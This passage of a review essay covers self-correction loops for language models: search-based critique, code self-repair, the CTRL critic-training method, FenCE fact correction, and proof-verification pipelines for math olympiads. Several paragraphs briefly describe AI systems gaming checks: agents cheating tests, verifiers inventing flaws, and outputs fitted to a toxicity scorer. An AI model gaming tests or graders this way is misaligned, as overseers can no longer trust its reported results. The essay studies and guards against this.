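Access to search doesn't fully explain CRITIC's gain on question answering. A method that searches while writing its first answer scored 8.2 points lower than CRITIC on average. Checking an existing answer may lead to better searches because the model already has a specific claim to confirm.

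Gou and colleagues also compared the loop with fresh attempts, but they helped both methods by using the reference answers to limit the loop's corrections to wrong answers and to pick the highest-scoring fresh attempt. ChatGPT's exact-match rate was 3.3 points higher with the loop, although fresh attempts did slightly better on TriviaQA. The fresh attempts had no search results, so they used fewer resources but had less information. The comparison therefore can't show how much the loop would gain if both methods used the same resources.

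Two or three rounds produced most of the benefit. On the questions, the loop also stopped early if two corrections in a row left the answer unchanged. This rule doesn't require a grader.

The largest reported effect was on offensive text. When ChatGPT received toxicity scores for its text from a scoring service, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. Without the service, the share rose to 22.3%. But the same service also scored the final text, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the text to that scorer.

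### Repairing code with tests

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied a loop in which a model reads the error message, explains the failure and rewrites the program. They compared this loop with having the model write the same number of programs independently. In both cases, a program succeeded if it passed all the tests.

GPT-4 did best when it wrote many different drafts of a program before repairing any. With ten drafts and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. The gains were larger on hard problems, with a relative gain of 34% for GPT-3.5 on the hardest ones.

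The quality of the explanations limited these gains. When human programmers explained the failures instead of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-3.5 also did better with repair than with independent attempts at every budget when GPT-4 explained the failures. But those budgets count only programs, so they leave out the extra cost of using GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 for the explanations.

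These models are old, but newer work also finds that outside feedback is important. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes, "no external signal, no reliable improvement". That is slightly too strong, since models have corrected their own answers to logical formulas very well. The survey also describes an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computing, including self-refinement and voting. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times as much computing.

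*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) is a better experiment because it separates the benefit of the information in a failed test from the benefit of trying again. It tests small code models with five versions of the feedback, including a placebo, at the same budget. A run succeeds only if at least one program passes both the public tests and tests left out of the prompt. According to the survey, the study attributes the value of feedback to the counterexample that a failed test provides, not to seeing the problem again.

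Coding agents often write their own tests, which tend to share the mistakes of the code, so a passing result is less informative. For example, if a user asks for customers sorted by surname and the agent misreads this as first name, it may write tests that expect the same wrong order, and the program will pass them. For this reason, CoSPlay, a method described in the survey, revises the tests along with the code.

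Software can check whether a program passes a test, but not whether the test reflects what the user asked for. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system that leaves that judgment to a separate reviewer. For coding tasks, the agents write and run tests to check that the program gives correct answers within the time limit. The reviewer then looks for a misunderstood problem or an attempt to cheat the tests, and can require another revision.

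### Training a critic on the corrections it causes

Poor explanations limit repair, so a developer can train a model to write better ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce CTRL, a two-stage training method that rewards a critic when its critique leads to a working program.

In the first, the generator writes a program and software runs it against the problem's tests. A model then sees the results and writes a critique. If the program failed some tests, for example, the prompt includes the error message and details of the failed test. The critic learns to write similar critiques without seeing the test results.

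In the second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program. The generator, which doesn't change during training, writes one revision for each critique, and software tests the revisions. A critique earns a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses the reward relative to the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
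```

If one critique out of four leads to a working program, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

The critic also learns to avoid critiques that lead the generator to break correct programs, because such critiques earn 0. Critiques led the generator to break 38% of its correct programs per round after the first stage and 11% after the second.

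Only training requires the tests. After training, the critic reads the problem and the program, and the loop stops when the critic judges the program correct. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator. The paper reports fixed and broken programs as shares of all programs, and the last two columns convert these shares to correction and corruption rates.

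| Critic | Solved after one round | Solved after five rounds | Wrong programs fixed after five | Right programs broken after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model, untrained | 8.4% | 9.2% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 12.5% | 8% | 31% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 16.2% | 10% | 11% |

Without a critic, the generator solved 7.9%, so five rounds with CTRL doubled its success rate. The trained critic fixed more programs than GPT-4o and broke far fewer, even though it started as the same model as the generator.

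One round with CTRL also matched one round in which the untrained model saw the real test results before writing its critique. When those results went straight to the generator, it scored only 9.0%. Olausson and colleagues likewise found that error messages help little with repair.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On MBPP+, an easier set of programming tasks, five rounds raised the pass rate only from 77.8% to 78.7%. When GPT-4o was the generator, CTRL worked well on CodeContests, but the untrained Qwen critic did better on the LiveCodeBench benchmark (35.5% against 34.1% after five rounds). Programs revised with CTRL also timed out more often than first attempts on LiveCodeBench (16.6% against 10.5%).

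It isn't clear that CTRL beats resampling. The main results compare critics with each other and with a single attempt. A simulation in the paper favours critiques over independent attempts, but it assumes that even a weak critic fixes 15% of wrong programs per attempt, and CTRL fixed about 5% in its first round on CodeContests. A fresh attempt solves 7.9% of all the problems, though probably a smaller share of those on which the first attempt failed. A direct test would give the generator fresh attempts at the problems CTRL sends back.

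### Correcting facts in the training data

FenCE is a grader that writes detailed critiques of factual claims. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to read a claim and retrieved documents, explain whether the documents support it, and label it as supported, contradicted or unverified. The documents come from a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts. Across ten fact-checking datasets, FenCE had 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the same model before training and 75.3% for GPT-4.

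Xie and colleagues then used it to improve another model's training data:

1. The generator writes several answers to each prompt, and a model splits them into separate claims.
2. FenCE checks each claim against retrieved documents.
3. If a claim fails, the generator has to say whether it is true, false or unknown, without seeing the documents.
4. If the generator answers "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using FenCE's critique.
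5. FenCE scores the original and revised answers by their share of factual claims, and training makes the generator favour the high-scoring ones.

The deletion rule exists because training a model on facts it can barely recall may make it more likely to invent others. There would be less reason to delete such a claim in a loop that edits live answers, since the retrieved document can supply the right fact.

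In short biographies, Llama 3 8B averaged 17.8 correct facts and 17.2 errors before training, and 20.4 correct facts and 10.8 errors after. The share of its claims that were correct rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. It also gave more correct facts, so the improvement can't come only from saying less. However, the evaluation used the same three kinds of sources as the training, so it may favour a model trained on them.

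Most of the gain came from choosing among answers. Training on FenCE's ranking of the original answers, with no revisions, raised the share of factual claims to 60.9%. Correcting false claims as well raised it to 64.4%, and deleting false claims about facts outside the generator's knowledge added the last percentage point. Revision therefore helped beyond selection, but the comparison isn't equal because revision also produced extra answers to train on.

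The trained model writes each biography once, without a grader or a search engine. FenCE is therefore evidence that critiques can improve training data, but it doesn't test whether they can improve an answer when the model is responding to a user.

### Proofs that have to pass many checks

The most impressive loops are in competition mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model drafts a proof and tries to improve it. The system then uses a second prompt to generate a step-by-step bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the argument. In another step, it can delete mistaken complaints from the report before the model revises the proof. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row.

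Huang and Yang's system solved 5 of the 6 problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In an independent evaluation, the same models scored only 21% to 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and selected the best by its own assessment. However, Huang and Yang could run their whole procedure several times to get a solution, so the 32 attempts may have used much less compute. The independent evaluators also tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

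Requiring a proof to pass several checks reduces the risk of accepting a wrong one, but it also gives false alarms more chances to reject a right one. The earlier example grader has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. If its checks are independent, a wrong proof passes five checks 1% of the time, and a right one passes them 59% of the time. If a proof had to pass 64 checks, a right one would get through about once in 850 tries. For a right proof to have an even chance of passing all 64, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 1%.

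Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use exactly this 64-check rule, so false alarms were a serious concern. They first trained a verifier to predict the scores that human experts gave to proofs. This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

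```
reward = format × score accuracy × report quality
```

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score accompanied by an invented problem receives little reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied part of the training reward, so the true improvement may be smaller.

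For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from its checks, favouring reports that found problems, and writes a revision for each pair, which gives 512 new proofs per round. If each of those also gets 64 checks, a round takes 32,768 checks, and the search can last 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

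*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that officially entered the 2026 olympiad, using three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first round produced 384 proofs per problem, and a proof passed only if it got a perfect score on all 16 checks. If none passed, the models revised up to 16 of the best proofs using the reports on them, for up to eight rounds. The three versions then scored each finalist 48 times to choose the submission.

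The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It had found all six submitted proofs after generating about 707 million tokens and using 1,464 GPU-hours. Completing the rounds in progress brought the total to 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours, more compute than most everyday tasks would justify.

All this checking did not remove the graders' shared mistakes. The system's own checks and a separate jury of models both estimated a total of about 32 points. The whole difference from the official total came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official markers gave one point each.

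In tests on development problems, doubling the attempts from one version of Nemotron added little, while a second version solved problems that the first could not. This agrees with Olausson and colleagues' finding that varied drafts matter, and suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should first use it to try different starting points.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by running the same models in two systems on the 2026 problems. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn loop, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both systems. None of the other models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, so the loop couldn't make up for every weakness in the generator. The two systems may have used different amounts of computing, so the gains don't establish an advantage over resampling.

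Model graders can also be reliable on research problems when they are strict. In *QED* (2026), a grader based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. With a sample this small, however, up to 16% of the proofs that such a grader accepts could still be wrong (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right.

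A programmatic checker can do better still if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, where software verifies every step. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, the checker also confirms that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. An error in translating the problem into Lean can still produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. After the formal check, *Magenta* (2026) therefore has a model grader compare the Lean proof with the original problem and the prose solution. The grader rejects the result if the Lean proof omits part of the prose argument.

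### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

The best-supported choice is to let a programmatic checker decide whatever it can. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on word-count tasks rose from 5% to nearly 100% when software gave it exact reports. A model or person still has to judge whatever the checker's rules don't cover.

Measurements also support limiting the number of rounds. CRITIC gained most in its first two or three rounds, and in FenCE's training, revising the data more than three times did not improve the final model. CTRL's success rate on CodeContests rose by 3.9 points in the first round, 2.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third, then by only 1.1 over the next two. Extra rounds can be harmful when the critic is weak. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained Qwen critic raised its own model's success rate from 30.5% to 32.1% in one round, but after five rounds the rate had fallen to 29.6%.

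Two or three rounds is therefore a sensible starting limit, and more are worth allowing only if measurements show a gain. Exact word counts are one exception, since GPT-5.6 Sol often needed several attempts to reach the target. Hard proofs may be another. When Moshkov and colleagues let their system keep running after the contest, it found a better proof of Problem 6 in round 8, after more than eight hours. Independent mathematicians gave that proof 4 points out of 7.

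Keeping the best version so far may improve results, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Both Shao's and Moshkov's systems keep old proofs along with their scores, so a bad revision doesn't replace a good proof. This could have helped on MBPP+, where five rounds of GPT-4o's critiques lowered the Qwen generator's pass rate from 77.8% to 74.6%. Using tests to choose between the old and new programs would have kept many broken revisions from replacing working versions. But the benefit depends on the scorer, since a grader may overrate a bad draft.

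Another plausible choice is to revise only the parts where the grader cited a defect. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, generators broke many constraints that the grader had not mentioned, and careful prompts didn't stop research agents from damaging their reports. Software could enforce the rule by locking every paragraph in which the grader cited no defect.

That rule suits a report with one wrong figure better than a program built on the wrong algorithm. CTRL's revisions resembled the original programs less than the untrained critic's did (average similarity of 0.31 versus 0.48), and they were more successful. For code, it may be better to allow large changes and rerun all the tests, but small edits are safer for a document without such tests.

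The last choice is to pass uncertain cases to a person. The benefit is easy to calculate but mostly unmeasured. If 90 of 100 outputs are right and the example grader checks each one twice, with independent mistakes, then on average it passes 74.5 outputs both times, flags 4.5 both times and gives split verdicts on 21. A person who reads those 21 will find 4.8 of the 10 wrong outputs. Another 1.6 wrong outputs pass both checks, compared with 4 that would pass a single check.

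If the grader always repeats its verdict, there are no split cases for the person to read, and 4 wrong outputs still pass. Nemotron's graders had a similar problem on Problems 3 and 6, where the extra jury agreed with a score that was too high. So a person should also read a random sample of the outputs that passed every check.
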